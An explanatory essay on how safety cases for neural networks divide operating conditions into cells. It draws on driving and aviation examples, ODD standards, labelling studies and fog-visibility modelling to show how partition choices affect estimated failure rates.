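# Choosing how to partition operating conditions when assuring neural network performance

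## What an operating domain is and why safety arguments divide it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build one that detects pedestrians, developers collect many labelled pictures and run an algorithm that adjusts the network's internal numbers until it labels most of those pictures correctly. Driver-assistance systems in cars use such detectors, and aviation companies want networks for jobs such as guiding a landing or spotting debris on a runway.

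Anyone who deploys a neural network in a safety-critical role has to make a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests. But nobody can test a network in every situation it will meet, and the tested situations are rarely a representative sample of those it meets in service. The usual solution is to divide the conditions of use into parts, test the network in each part, and combine the results to estimate its overall performance. The quality of that estimate depends heavily on how the conditions are divided.

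### Why a single score misleads

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs, getting 95% of the cats right but only 85% of the dogs. Two testers each check it with 1,000 pictures. One picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. The other picks 900 dogs and 100 cats and reports 86%. Neither has made a mistake. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about 3 to 4, the network would get 90.7% of randomly taken pictures right.

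An accuracy figure therefore depends on both the network and the mix of the test set, so it can change even when the network does not. Here, each tester can easily correct for the mix by weighting the rates for cats and dogs by their shares in Germany, which gives both testers 90.7%.

An average can also hide where the failures are. O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, trained a small network to move a simulated robot towards a goal while avoiding a moving obstacle. They ran 100,000 tests, spread evenly over the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the distance to the goal, which went up to 50 inches. The robot collided with the obstacle in 5.47% of the tests, but only when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away. At those distances, the collision rate works out at about 24%.

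### Conditions, inputs and cells

A system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which its developers specify it to work. The term comes from the car industry. SAE International's standard J3016 defines it as the operating conditions for which a vehicle or driving feature is designed, including any limits on weather, geography, time of day and the kind of road or traffic. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, explains that a car's cameras may work poorly when bright sunlight strikes them at a low angle, so the ODD has to cover lighting. Condition variables are properties of the situation that help to describe the domain, such as rain rate, time of day and distance to an object.

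The ODD is different from the network's input space, which is everything the network can receive. For a camera, that means every possible image, which is too many for any test to sample thoroughly. A single condition, such as a wet road at dusk, can produce countless images. Some conditions never reach the network. In the robot experiment, the obstacle's starting time was one of the domain's three variables, but O'Brien and colleagues gave the network no timing information. Safety arguments mostly divide the operating conditions rather than the input space, because people can name conditions, measure them and look up how often they occur.

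A partition divides the domain into non-overlapping parts, called cells, that together make up the whole. For example, four kinds of weather and three levels of light make twelve cells. If nine of them contain test data, coverage is 75%.

Data with full coverage can still miss relevant conditions, because coverage counts only the cells defined in the partition. Completeness is the stronger property that no relevant part of the domain is missing from the data. Representativeness means that conditions occur in the data in the same proportions as in operation. The operational profile lists how often each cell occurs in operation.

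Completeness and representativeness can conflict. A test set with equal numbers of images from every cell may be complete, but it is almost certainly not representative. A random sample tends to be representative but may be incomplete. If a condition occurs once in 10,000 situations, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it about nine times out of ten, even though that condition may be the one that matters for safety.

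### Aviation's two domains

Aviation uses the same terms differently. In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes between the operational domain (OD) of the whole system and the ODD of its learned component, which consists of one or more trained models and the processing around them. EASA separates the two because a description of conditions good enough for designing an aircraft system is usually too coarse for choosing training data. The component's ODD therefore has to state the range and distribution of each parameter, and any dependencies between parameters. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that what carmakers call the ODD is closer to EASA's OD.

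Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, show how one domain gives rise to the other. Their example aircraft has a flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound). Designers assign a learned component the takeoff regime, the part of this envelope from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little takeoff data from below sea level to train on, so the designers restrict the model inside the component to altitudes at or above sea level. Takeoffs from airfields below sea level remain in the component's domain, so something other than the model must handle them.

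The upper speed limit has a problem too, because heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 on takeoff. Either the design excludes them, or a requirement is missing and will be discovered only in service. A failure rate for the model would not help with either gap, because both lie outside the region where the rate was measured.

### From cells to a failure rate

With a partition in hand, the basic inference is a weighted sum:

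F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

F is the failure rate in operation, n is the number of cells, p₁ is the probability that a situation in operation falls into cell 1, and f₁ is the network's failure rate in that cell. O'Brien and colleagues write the same sum for the probability of success, and they estimate each cell's success rate by dividing the number of successful tests in the cell by the total number of tests there. Every cell therefore needs at least one test, and in practice many more to get a useful statistical bound on the rate.

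The sum is useful because its probabilities and failure rates can come from different sources. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a perception network that its developers test in Palo Alto and then use in Seattle. Weather records supply the probabilities for Seattle and the Palo Alto tests supply the failure rates, so nobody has to record or label images in Seattle.

For the result to be valid, three things have to be true:

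- The cells exhaust the domain.
- The failure rate measured in each cell holds there in operation.
- The probabilities are right.

If 1% of real situations fall outside every cell, the network could fail in all of them and the sum would not change. An error of that size may be tolerable when sorting a photo album, but it is far too large for a system that aims at one failure in 10,000. Hawkins warns that conditions left out of an ODD may also drop out of the assurance process and lead to unanticipated hazards. Published lists of driving conditions help to catch known omissions, but he notes that none is claimed to guarantee completeness. Wrong probabilities cause the kind of error the two testers made with their cats and dogs, which better data on how often each condition occurs can correct.

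The assumption about failure rates is harder to check, because a cell's average doesn't show how performance varies within the cell. Suppose a detector finds 95% of pedestrians on lit streets at night and 70% on unlit ones. Its developers test it at night, with 80% of the test pedestrians on lit streets, and record the result in a single cell called "night" as 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. They then sell the detector to a town where only 20% of night-time encounters with pedestrians are on lit streets. There it finds 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%. It misses two and a half times as many pedestrians at night as the safety case predicted, even though the town's night-time conditions were all inside the tested domain.

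Reweighting "night" against "day" does not fix this. Say the detector finds 98% of pedestrians by day, and 30% of the town's encounters happen at night. Using the correct share of night, the developers predict that it will find 95.6% overall. It actually finds 91.1%, so it misses 8.9% of pedestrians instead of the expected 4.4%. A different share of night would change how much the error affects the total, but the 90% detection rate used for night would still be wrong. The only fix is to split the night cell and find out how many of the town's encounters happen under street lights.

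The error is the product of two differences. The test mix and the town's mix differ by 60 percentage points, and the two detection rates differ by 25, so the shortfall is 0.60 × 0.25, or 15 points. If either difference were zero, there would be no error. A cell is therefore safe to use if the network fails at the same rate throughout it (the uniformity assumption), because any sample then represents the whole cell. A cell is also safe if the mix of situations inside it is the same in the tests as in operation, but this can stop being true as soon as the system moves to another town.

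Real cars have shown much the same pattern. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports a study of nearly 1,500 crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020. Cars with automatic emergency braking for pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than the same models without it. The researchers also knew the lighting for nearly 650 of the crashes. Braking systems cut the odds of a crash by 32% in daylight and by 33% under artificial light at dawn, dusk or night, but made no difference on unlit roads at night. The important division was between lit and dark, so a single "night" cell would have combined lit roads, where the systems helped, with unlit roads, where they did not.

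These cars are now old. In tests by the American Automobile Association (AAA, 2025), the share of night-time collisions that such systems avoided rose from 0% in 2019 to 60% in 2025. A failure rate becomes outdated when the network it describes is replaced, even if the cells stay the same.

### What the description leaves out

In the invented town, the missing variable was street lighting. O'Brien and colleagues describe this kind of problem by distinguishing fully observed domains from partly observed ones. A domain is fully observed if its description includes every variable, in the environment and in the system, that affects the outcome. A deterministic network then always gets the same result, success or failure, in the same exact scenario. A domain is partly observed if its description leaves out some of those variables. The network may then succeed in a described scenario one time and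 fail in it the next, so we can at most assign that scenario a probability of success.

They class images as partly observed because many different pixel patterns can count as "a tree in the rain". O'Brien and colleagues derive their weighted sum for a numerical, fully observed domain and leave partly observed domains to future work. Anyone who applies the sum to camera images goes beyond that derivation and must argue separately that the undescribed variables will not make the rates inaccurate.

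Dividing operating conditions into finer cells does not make up for a missing variable. If the developers divided "night" by the clock into a hundred slices, nearly every slice would still include both lit and unlit streets. If they added street lighting, each cell would still average over what pedestrians wear, however precise the lux readings. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests of whether clothes that make people stand out to human drivers hide them from automatic braking. Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* reports the results of runs at 25 mph with the crosswalk unlit or lit to 10 or 20 lux. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run, but a Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips.

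EASA and Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data of this kind, which lies inside the ODD as written but would fall outside a better description with at least one more parameter. The name fits because the missing parameter usually becomes apparent only when the system meets such a case.

Missing data can mislead in a similar way even when the variable is on the list. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) examines how well a network detects people at different light levels. The researchers divided the range into ten intervals with roughly 500 correct detections in each, and very dark images were so scarce that the darkest interval had to be wide. Performance was nearly constant across the range, but the researchers caution that this holds only within the limits of the data collected. The result is not evidence about light levels darker than those in the data set, and a wide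 interval can hide a drop in performance at its dark end.

### An idea borrowed from software testing

The practice of dividing a domain and testing each part is much older than neural networks. Software testers sort a program's possible inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike, and run a few tests from each. For example, a ticket machine that charges half fare under 12, full fare from 12 to 64, and nothing from 65 has three classes. A tester who tries age 30 can predict the result for age 40, because the program runs the same instructions for both. Testers can take the classes from the written rules, then check whether the branches in the source code match. If a test fails, someone finds and corrects the faulty line.

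Wiesbrock deliberately applies equivalence classes from software testing to neural networks, treating each cell as one class. He also adapts the uniformity assumption from software testing. For ordinary software, this assumption requires testers to keep dividing until any two tests from the same class are equally good at exposing a given error. His statistical version for networks requires them to keep dividing until the failure rate is likely to be equal across samples from the same cell.

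Developers cannot read the classes off a neural network, because it has no visible branch for "unlit street" or "reflective strips". Wiesbrock notes that when a network mistakes a cat for a dog, developers cannot find where in the network the error occurred, so they cannot fix it there. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are jointly drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, list this as a gap in current certification. Engineers can trace source code back to its intended functions, but they cannot directly do so with the low-level design that training produces.

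Wiesbrock concedes that hardly anyone with realistic resources could systematically refine a partition until the failure rate is uniform. He advises making the partition as fine as possible, arguing that any approximation of the real population is better than none. That is reasonable for an estimate but gives weaker support to a safety claim, because fine cells drawn along the wrong variables don't reduce the error and spread the tests more thinly.

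Developers also can't copy a partition that worked for someone else. The Honda, Mazda and Subaru were tested with the same dummy, clothes and lamps. Clothing and lighting clearly belong in a partition for the first two, but the Subaru's single collision gives little reason to divide its results by either. Ticket machines from two makers would also need different partitions if their rules differed, but a tester could look up those rules. A trained network has no such rules to look up, so a proposed set of cells is a guess about where the network fails, and only tests inside those cells can show whether the guess is right.

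## Dividing conditions into categories that people recognise

The first guess at how to partition driving conditions usually comes from everyday words such as rain, fog, night and motorway. Cells or labels that follow human concepts like these are condition categories. Standards bodies have arranged them into long lists, and the people who label driving data use shorter ones.

### The standard lists

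Much of the vocabulary comes from *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (PAS 1883), which the British standards body BSI published in 2020. It sorts operating conditions under three headings. Scenery is everything that stays in place, such as roads, junctions, tunnels and street lights. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and radio connections. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the automated vehicle itself. ISO 34503 (International Organization for Standardization, 2023) uses the same three headings. BSI withdrew its own list in March 2025, and PAS 1883 is now a guide to applying the ISO standard, according to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025).

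Developers can fill in the list as a checklist. In one of BSI's examples, the vehicle may drive on motorways but not minor roads, and on asphalt but not cobblestones. It also needs lanes at least 3.7 metres wide. BSI warns that a table may miss dependencies, such as a vehicle being allowed on motorways only in dry weather, so it also shows how to write an ODD in sentences. Leaving out detail makes the commitment larger, because a developer who allows "rainfall" without naming any subcategory has to comply with all of them, including cloudbursts.

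The format also works outside the car industry. In *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, Werner (2025) adapted ISO's tables to an open-source system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Werner first listed the conditions for the whole system, then decided one by one which mattered to each of its two learned components.

### Measurements with names, and judgements with units

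BSI's 2020 text gives numerical limits for several categories:

| Condition | Categories and limits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Light: under 2.5 mm/h; moderate: 2.5–7.6; heavy: 7.6–50; violent: 50–100; cloudburst: over 100 | Measured rate |
| Snow | Light: visibility over 1 km; moderate: 0.5–1 km; heavy: under 0.5 km | A person's judgement of visibility |
| Light | Day: over 2,000 lux; low-ambient: 1–2,000 lux; night: under 1 lux | Measured illuminance |

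The rain categories are ranges of measured rainfall, and their limits are conventions. BSI classes 20 mm of rain in an hour as heavy, but iHydro Sarawak (2026), a Malaysian state's rainfall service, classes it as moderate because its heavy category starts at 31 mm in an hour. BSI lets developers choose other limits, but they must state the period and area over which they measure the rate.

The category depends on the period over which rain is measured. A ten-minute burst at 60 mm/h is violent rain when measured over one minute. If the rest of the hour is dry, the hourly total is 10 mm, which is heavy rain on BSI's scale and light rain on Sarawak's.

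The snow categories have visibility limits in kilometres but still depend on someone's judgement. BSI explains that snowfall rates are hard to measure, and that the effect on a vehicle may depend more on how fast snow builds up on surfaces. In connection with fog and dust, BSI also mentions that visibility describes what people can see, so it applies directly only to sensors that work with visible light.

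The light categories are also measured ranges, but very wide ones. The band between day and night spans a 2,000-fold difference in illuminance, so it could contain both a gloomy afternoon and a midnight street where the lamps give 10 lux. BSI therefore lists artificial light as a separate attribute.

### Labels on driving images

Most driving datasets have much coarser categories. *BDD100K* (2018) introduced a widely used dataset in which each image has one of six weather tags, one of six scene types and one of three times of day. The tags don't record severity, as *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) points out, so drizzle and a downpour get the same tag. Some images have no defined value for a tag, and that study left them out of any group that depended on that tag.

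Researchers also redraw the categories to suit their purposes. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested pedestrian detectors using labels for BDD100K that count dawn and dusk as day. If a detector performs poorly at dusk, its daytime score falls, and nobody can tell from the score that dusk is the cause.

*Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026) uses a more careful scheme. Three people labelled each of 503,875 images for 12 weather attributes, including road spray and water on the windscreen. Weather intensity could be low, medium or high. Light could be day, night, sunset, sunrise or artificial light, so a lit street at night fits two categories.

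The researchers used the label that the majority of the three people chose. When all three disagreed, the researchers marked the attribute as unknown or excluded it. That is sensible for training a classifier, but in a safety test it would remove the conditions people find hardest to classify, which vehicles will still encounter on the road.

### Why people keep using categories

Categories suit the people who find hazards, run the vehicles and approve them. Hazard analysts work through lists of things that could go wrong. CV-HAZOP, one such list for computer vision, has 1,470 entries covering light sources, the air, objects, the camera and the algorithm. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used 954 of those entries to decide which changes to an image, such as frost or blur, could lead to an accident.

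Operators need rules they can apply on the spot. BSI gives the example of a vehicle with a top speed of 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain. A dispatcher can follow that rule by checking whether it is raining.

Outsiders can also challenge categories they recognise. ISO suggests that a city council might write an ODD into its contract for an automated transport service. If a bidder's checklist excludes cobblestones, a councillor can object that the old town has cobbled streets. The councillor would find it much harder to challenge a list of image statistics. Regulators have a similar interest. Connected Automated Driving (2023) notes that the European Union's act on automated driving systems, adopted in August 2022, highlights the importance of the ODD.

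The most practical advantage of categories is that they work on old recordings. Nobody can now measure the rainfall in a video from 2018, but a person can see that it was raining, and increasingly so can a machine. In *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a general-purpose vision-language model labelled 7,450 driving frames that people had also labelled. It matched the human labels for time of day in every frame and for weather in 83.57% of frames. The researchers call this agreement rather than accuracy because the human labels may be ambiguous.

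### Scoring detectors by weather

Once the images have labels, it is easy to score a model on each category. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested them on images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC.

Their measure was mAP50, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and lower when it makes more false detections. The table gives each detector's score in clear weather and the percentage by which it fell in the other conditions.

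| Detector | Clear score | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

All five detectors performed far worse at night than in any other condition, and the differences are large enough to guide further testing. The zeros for fog need more careful interpretation.

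Faster R-CNN scored 0.60 in fog and 0.56 in clear weather, but Mahin and colleagues record any improvement as a drop of 0%. Fog is unlikely to have helped. The clear and foggy images come from different datasets, so the roads, cameras and traffic differ as well as the weather. Without clear-weather images from ACDC, the study cannot separate the effect of the weather from that of changing datasets.

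The averages also hide the result that matters most for safety. YOLO11m's overall score did not fall in fog, but its score for people fell by 10%. Better scores for trucks and buses offset that drop, even though the fog images contained only 23 buses, which the average weights the same as 2,134 cars. Faster R-CNN found 17 of the 23 buses, or 74%, but with so few buses its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 52% to 90%.

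A safety engineer could not use these figures in the weighted sum for failures in operation. The mAP50 score combines results over many settings of a detector's confidence threshold, whereas a vehicle in service would normally use one. The table also has no cell for a rainy night, and the "fog" column doesn't show how much contrast the fog removed. All five detectors were trained only on data from clear daylight. A manufacturer would normally include bad weather in the training data, so its detector could have quite different weak points.

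### How well people agree

When categories rest on judgement, their consistency depends on the people who apply them. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026) asked 22 people to classify the view of Mount Fuji in webcam images as perfect, clear, cloudy or obscured, or to mark the image as unusable. Although the labellers had written rules, they chose the same class as a reference labeller only 49.1% of the time. Merging the four classes into "good" and "poor" raised agreement to 90.2%.

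Most of the confusion was between neighbouring classes. When the reference label was "cloudy", 59% of the votes were for "obscured" and 21% for "cloudy". The reference labeller was also inconsistent, changing 54% of the labels when given 232 of the same images three months later. Some of those changes were probably to "unusable", which was not an option the first time. Among the 161 images that got a visibility class both times, 89% stayed on the same side of the line between good and poor visibility.

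These were scenic views, and the labellers typically spent only a few seconds on each. People may do better on driving images, especially with simple categories. *Bias Behind the Wheel* reports high agreement on whether an image is rainy. But the Mount Fuji results show a problem with Wiesbrock's advice to make a partition as fine as possible. If people assign the cells by eye, finer cells may only make the labelling less consistent, and five grades of fog are of little use if two labellers would sort the same images differently.

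### Networks have different difficulties

People and networks find different things hard, as the IIHS tests with reflective strips suggest, so even perfect agreement on a category would not make it a good cell.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar mismatch, using 7,718 participants and 14 kinds of image damage. Different types of visual noise affected people in much the same way, but networks reacted to them differently. A cell called "noisy image" might therefore cover conditions in which a network's performance varies widely.

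In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the SAFECOMP 2024 conference, Ryan and McDermid use this to object to relying on human-defined ODDs. They start with an ordinary machine that is safe within a certain temperature range. Engineers design its parts for that range, and a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves it. A human operator understands the limit in much the same way as the designers did.

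None of this applies well to a neural network. Nobody designs its internal parts to work in fog, and it processes arrays of numbers without any human understanding of its surroundings. Ryan and McDermid show a detector that mistook street art on a building for a bus. They also cite the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test vehicle kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. They expect a tighter ODD and more training data to fix only some of these gaps, while giving developers false confidence about the rest.

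They propose that engineers probe the network to find out where it actually works, then design monitors and other protections for the conditions where it does not. They admit they do not know how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the network's internal workings into terms a safety analyst could use, and the results might change whenever developers retrained the network.

The objection is strong against treating the ODD as evidence that the network works inside it, because no list of weather categories would have revealed the problem with the street art. The objection is weaker as a reason to abandon human categories, because engineers have to choose some conditions to test. In Mahin and colleagues' comparison, which is a simple test of this kind, the detectors seemed to have far more trouble with darkness than with fog.

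The results must also be readable. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) trained a monitor on the conditions in which a perception system was unreliable, then turned what the monitor had learned into a readable ODD. Its safety case left out two of the regions the monitor had identified. This approach is close to what Ryan and McDermid want, although the final description is still in human terms.

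### Human tolerance as a yardstick

Hu and colleagues instead measure how much an image can change before people start making mistakes, then require the network to cope with at least that much change. This approach does not assume that networks see as people do.

They first needed a common scale for changes as different as frost and blur. They used an existing measure, Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of an image's visual information survives. For changes that visibly degrade an image, they define visual change as:

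Δ = 1 − VIF

A value of 0 means that the image has lost nothing, and 1 means that it has lost everything.

About 2,000 participants saw images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. Hu and colleagues sorted the altered images by Δ and looked for the point where people's accuracy dropped significantly, which for frost was 0.84. They therefore require a network to be at least as accurate on frosted images with Δ up to 0.84 as on the originals. Under a second type of requirement, the network's answers only have to stay the same, so testers can check it without labelling the images.

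None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Frost more than doubled the error rate of ResNet50, a standard network, from 0.43% to 0.93%, although its accuracy fell only from 99.57% to 99.07%. Shen and colleagues later compared networks with people on images ranging from untouched to unrecognisable, and no network matched human performance across the whole range.

This answers part of Ryan and McDermid's objection well. The target is based on human perception, and tests show whether the network reaches it. This approach also gives a developer a reason to choose a particular limit, which a category such as "heavy frost" would not.

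But the limits do not transfer between types of image. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small pictures, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. Hu and colleagues therefore restrict each limit to images of the same kind, such as road scenes from one area taken with similar cameras. The requirement also compares average accuracy over the whole range, which dilutes any failure confined to a small part of it. Passing would show that a network tolerates artificial frost about as well as people do. Its developers would still have to show that real frost has the same effect, and that human performance is good enough for the job.

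### What categories do to a safety claim

Recognisable categories make it easier to defend the assumption that the cells cover the whole domain. Anyone familiar with the roads can read the list and point out missing conditions, and a pair such as "rain" and "no rain" covers every case by definition. ISO still accepts that no practical operational design domain (ODD) will cover everything a vehicle may meet, so it calls for an objective boundary and a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle crosses it.

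The assumption most likely to fail is that the failure rate measured in each cell holds in operation. A label such as "rain" covers a wide range of conditions and does not record their mix in the test, so it can lead to the same error as the single "night" cell, which combined lit and unlit streets.

Categories can also undermine the assumption that the probabilities are right if the failure rates and the frequencies come from different sources. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in light fog and 10% in dense fog, and half of all encounters in fog are in dense fog, so it misses 6% overall. Suppose also that labellers recognise all the dense fog but call 60% of the light fog dense, much as Bible and colleagues' labellers did with cloudy views. Out of 1,000 test encounters, they label 800 as dense, with 56 misses, and 200 as light, with 4 misses, so the measured miss rates are 7% for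 "dense" and 2% for "light".

If the same labellers estimate how often each kind of fog occurs in service, they will call 80% of it dense. The weighted sum is then 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 2% = 6%, which is correct despite the mislabelling. But if the developers take the frequencies from a visibility sensor, which correctly reports that half the fog is dense, they get 0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × 2% = 4.5%. The more accurate weather data has made the estimate a quarter too low. To use the sensor's frequencies safely, the developers would have to sort the test images by measured visibility too.

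## Dividing conditions by measured physical quantities

Condition variables measured in units such as metres, lux or millimetres per hour are physical quantities. Sorting test images by measured visibility gives the cells boundaries that anyone can check, but someone has to record the visibility when the camera takes each picture. Two calibrated sensors side by side should agree that visibility is between 100 and 200 metres, whereas two labellers may disagree about whether a fog is dense.

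A measurement is useful in a safety argument only if it relates to what the network receives. In fog, a camera-based network receives an image made from light that has passed through the fog, not a visibility value in metres. The light's passage through the fog and the camera's conversion of it into an image can each change how much the measured visibility matters.

### From the weather to the pixels

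Engineers can take measurements at three points along the way:

| Where | What they can measure | How |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Visibility, illuminance, rain rate, distance to an object | Visibility sensor, light meter, rain gauge, laser rangefinder |
| Sensor | Exposure time, gain (how much the camera amplifies its signal), electrons released by the light | Camera settings and calibration |
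| Image | Brightness, contrast, number of pixels on an object | Calculation from the pixels |

A large change in the environment may barely change the image. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) describes tests of a small robot arm in normal light and in low light, where the illuminance at its two cameras was about ten times lower. Both cameras set their exposure automatically, so the average brightness of their images fell by factors of only 1.03 and 1.24. A partition by lux would put the two sets of tests far apart, although one camera's images looked practically the same in both.

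Equally bright images can differ in quality, because a camera that amplifies a weak signal also amplifies the noise in it. *Making the Discrete Continuous* measures light by the number of electrons it releases in the camera's sensor. The researchers tested a person detector on real images and on images artificially darkened from 235 electrons to 2. Detection performance fell by about 35% when they raised the gain to compensate for the darkening, as a camera's automatic settings would, and fell further when they left the gain unchanged. The effect of a given light level therefore depends partly on the gain, which developers would have to fix or record along with the lux.

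Rain is awkward to measure. *Is it Raining Outside?* (2019) used two instruments to check whether surveillance cameras could detect it. One was a traditional gauge with a small bucket that tips after every 0.2 mm of rain. At 2 mm/h it tips every six minutes, but at 0.1 mm/h it tips only once in two hours, so a short video of drizzle could easily be labelled dry. The other was a laser instrument that detects individual drops and responds much faster.

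Engineers can produce artificial rain on a test track, at rates of up to about 104 mm/h at one facility. The nominal rate describes the equipment, but a sensor is affected by the water between it and the object and by any water on the sensor itself. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) therefore proposes judging artificial rain by its equivalent rainfall along the sensor's path.

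### Translating a landing approach into image conditions

Developers also have to translate the operating conditions of a whole system into conditions for the network inside it. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) do this in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* for a network that finds the runway in images from a camera on an aircraft's nose. The system has to work anywhere in an approach cone defined by six numerical ranges, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) from the aircraft's aiming point and a pitch of −8 to 0 degrees.

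For any position and attitude in the cone, two matrices give the exact positions of the runway's corners in the image. The first converts the corners into coordinates centred on the camera, and the second, which includes the focal length of the lens, converts those coordinates into positions in the image. Repeating this across the cone gives the range of places, sizes and shapes that a runway can have in the image. The limits on pitch, for instance, keep the runway away from the very top and bottom.

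Weather has no such exact conversion. Cappi and colleagues suggest describing it through image properties such as contrast and brightness, but developers have to justify that translation, and the distribution of those values may differ between airports such as Toulouse and Montreal. The software that produced the training images could not simulate bad weather or realistic nights, so the researchers restricted aircraft to using the system in clear daylight. They later added a flight simulator that can vary the weather.

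A program can also check whether data meet numerical conditions. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, or 64%, were inside the approach cone. They could check this because the dataset records the aircraft's position and attitude for each image. It doesn't record weather or lighting, so they could not check those conditions in the same way.

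Dario and colleagues then added artificial fog, blur and noise to their test images. A monitor that compares position and attitude with the cone cannot detect these changes, because they don't affect the aircraft's position or attitude. The researchers therefore used another monitor that measures four properties of the image, including brightness and saturation, and rejects values that would be extreme for the training data.

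### Fog, worked through to the image

For fog in daylight, a simple formula connects the weather to the image. Fog between a camera and an object blocks some of the object's light and adds scattered light of its own. The Koschmieder model describes both effects:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = exp(−βz)

I is the brightness that reaches the camera, J is the object's brightness without fog, and A is the brightness of the fog. The transmission, t, is the share of the object's light that gets through. It depends on the distance to the object in metres, z, and on the density of the fog, β.

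Subtracting A from both sides gives I − A = t × (J − A). The difference in brightness between the object and the fog shrinks to a fraction t of its original value, so t is also the fraction of contrast that the object keeps.

Visibility, V, is the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. Solving exp(−βV) = 0.02 gives V = 3.912/β, so the transmission can be written in terms of visibility:

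t = exp(−3.912 × z/V)

An object 40 m away keeps exp(−0.156), or about 86%, of its contrast when visibility is 1,000 m, but only exp(−1.565), or 21%, when visibility is 100 m. Meteorologists call any visibility below 1 km "fog", so a single "fog" cell would include both images that look almost clear and images in which the object has nearly disappeared. The table shows how much contrast remains at other distances.

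| Visibility | Object at 10 m | Object at 40 m | Object at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 96% | 86% | 68% |
| 200 m | 82% | 46% | 14% |
| 100 m | 68% | 21% | 2% |
| 50 m | 46% | 4% | under 0.1% |

The formula contains distance and visibility only as a ratio, so an object 10 m away in 100 m visibility keeps as much contrast as one 100 m away in 1,000 m visibility. Even a narrow visibility cell will mix easy and hard images unless the developers also split it into distance ranges.

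Visibility in metres also depends on the contrast threshold used to define it. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) uses a threshold of 5% instead of 2%, which gives V ≈ 3/β. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset with fog at about 165, 100 and 50 m, also uses 5%. Under this definition, an object 40 m away in 100 m visibility keeps 30% of its contrast, rather than 21%. If developers test at "100 m" under one definition and take the frequency of "100 m" fog from records that use the other, that frequency will apply to a different density of fog from the one they tested.

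Lidar measures distance with laser pulses that cross the fog twice, so FogDrive uses exp(−2αR) for a target at distance R, where α replaces β. If the fog weakens laser light as much as visible light, the 30% becomes 9%. FogDrive leaves its radar data unchanged, on the grounds that synthetic fog would not reproduce a real radar failure. For a car with all three sensors, the same visibility reading therefore corresponds to a different level of difficulty for each sensor.

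### Testing models on a scale in metres

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested five small vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on 1,000 photographs. They used another network to estimate how far away everything was, then used the Koschmieder model to add fog at eight levels, halving the visibility each time from 250 m to 1.95 m. The models had to identify an object inside a red box from four options, so guessing is right about 25% of the time.

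One of the models, Qwen3-VL-2B, was right 99% of the time on clear images and 97% of the time at a visibility of 62.5 m. Its accuracy fell to 74% at 15.6 m, 38% at 7.8 m and 25% at 3.9 m. The other models declined in much the same way. Their accuracy had fallen halfway from its clear-image value to chance at visibilities between 12.1 and 15.9 m.

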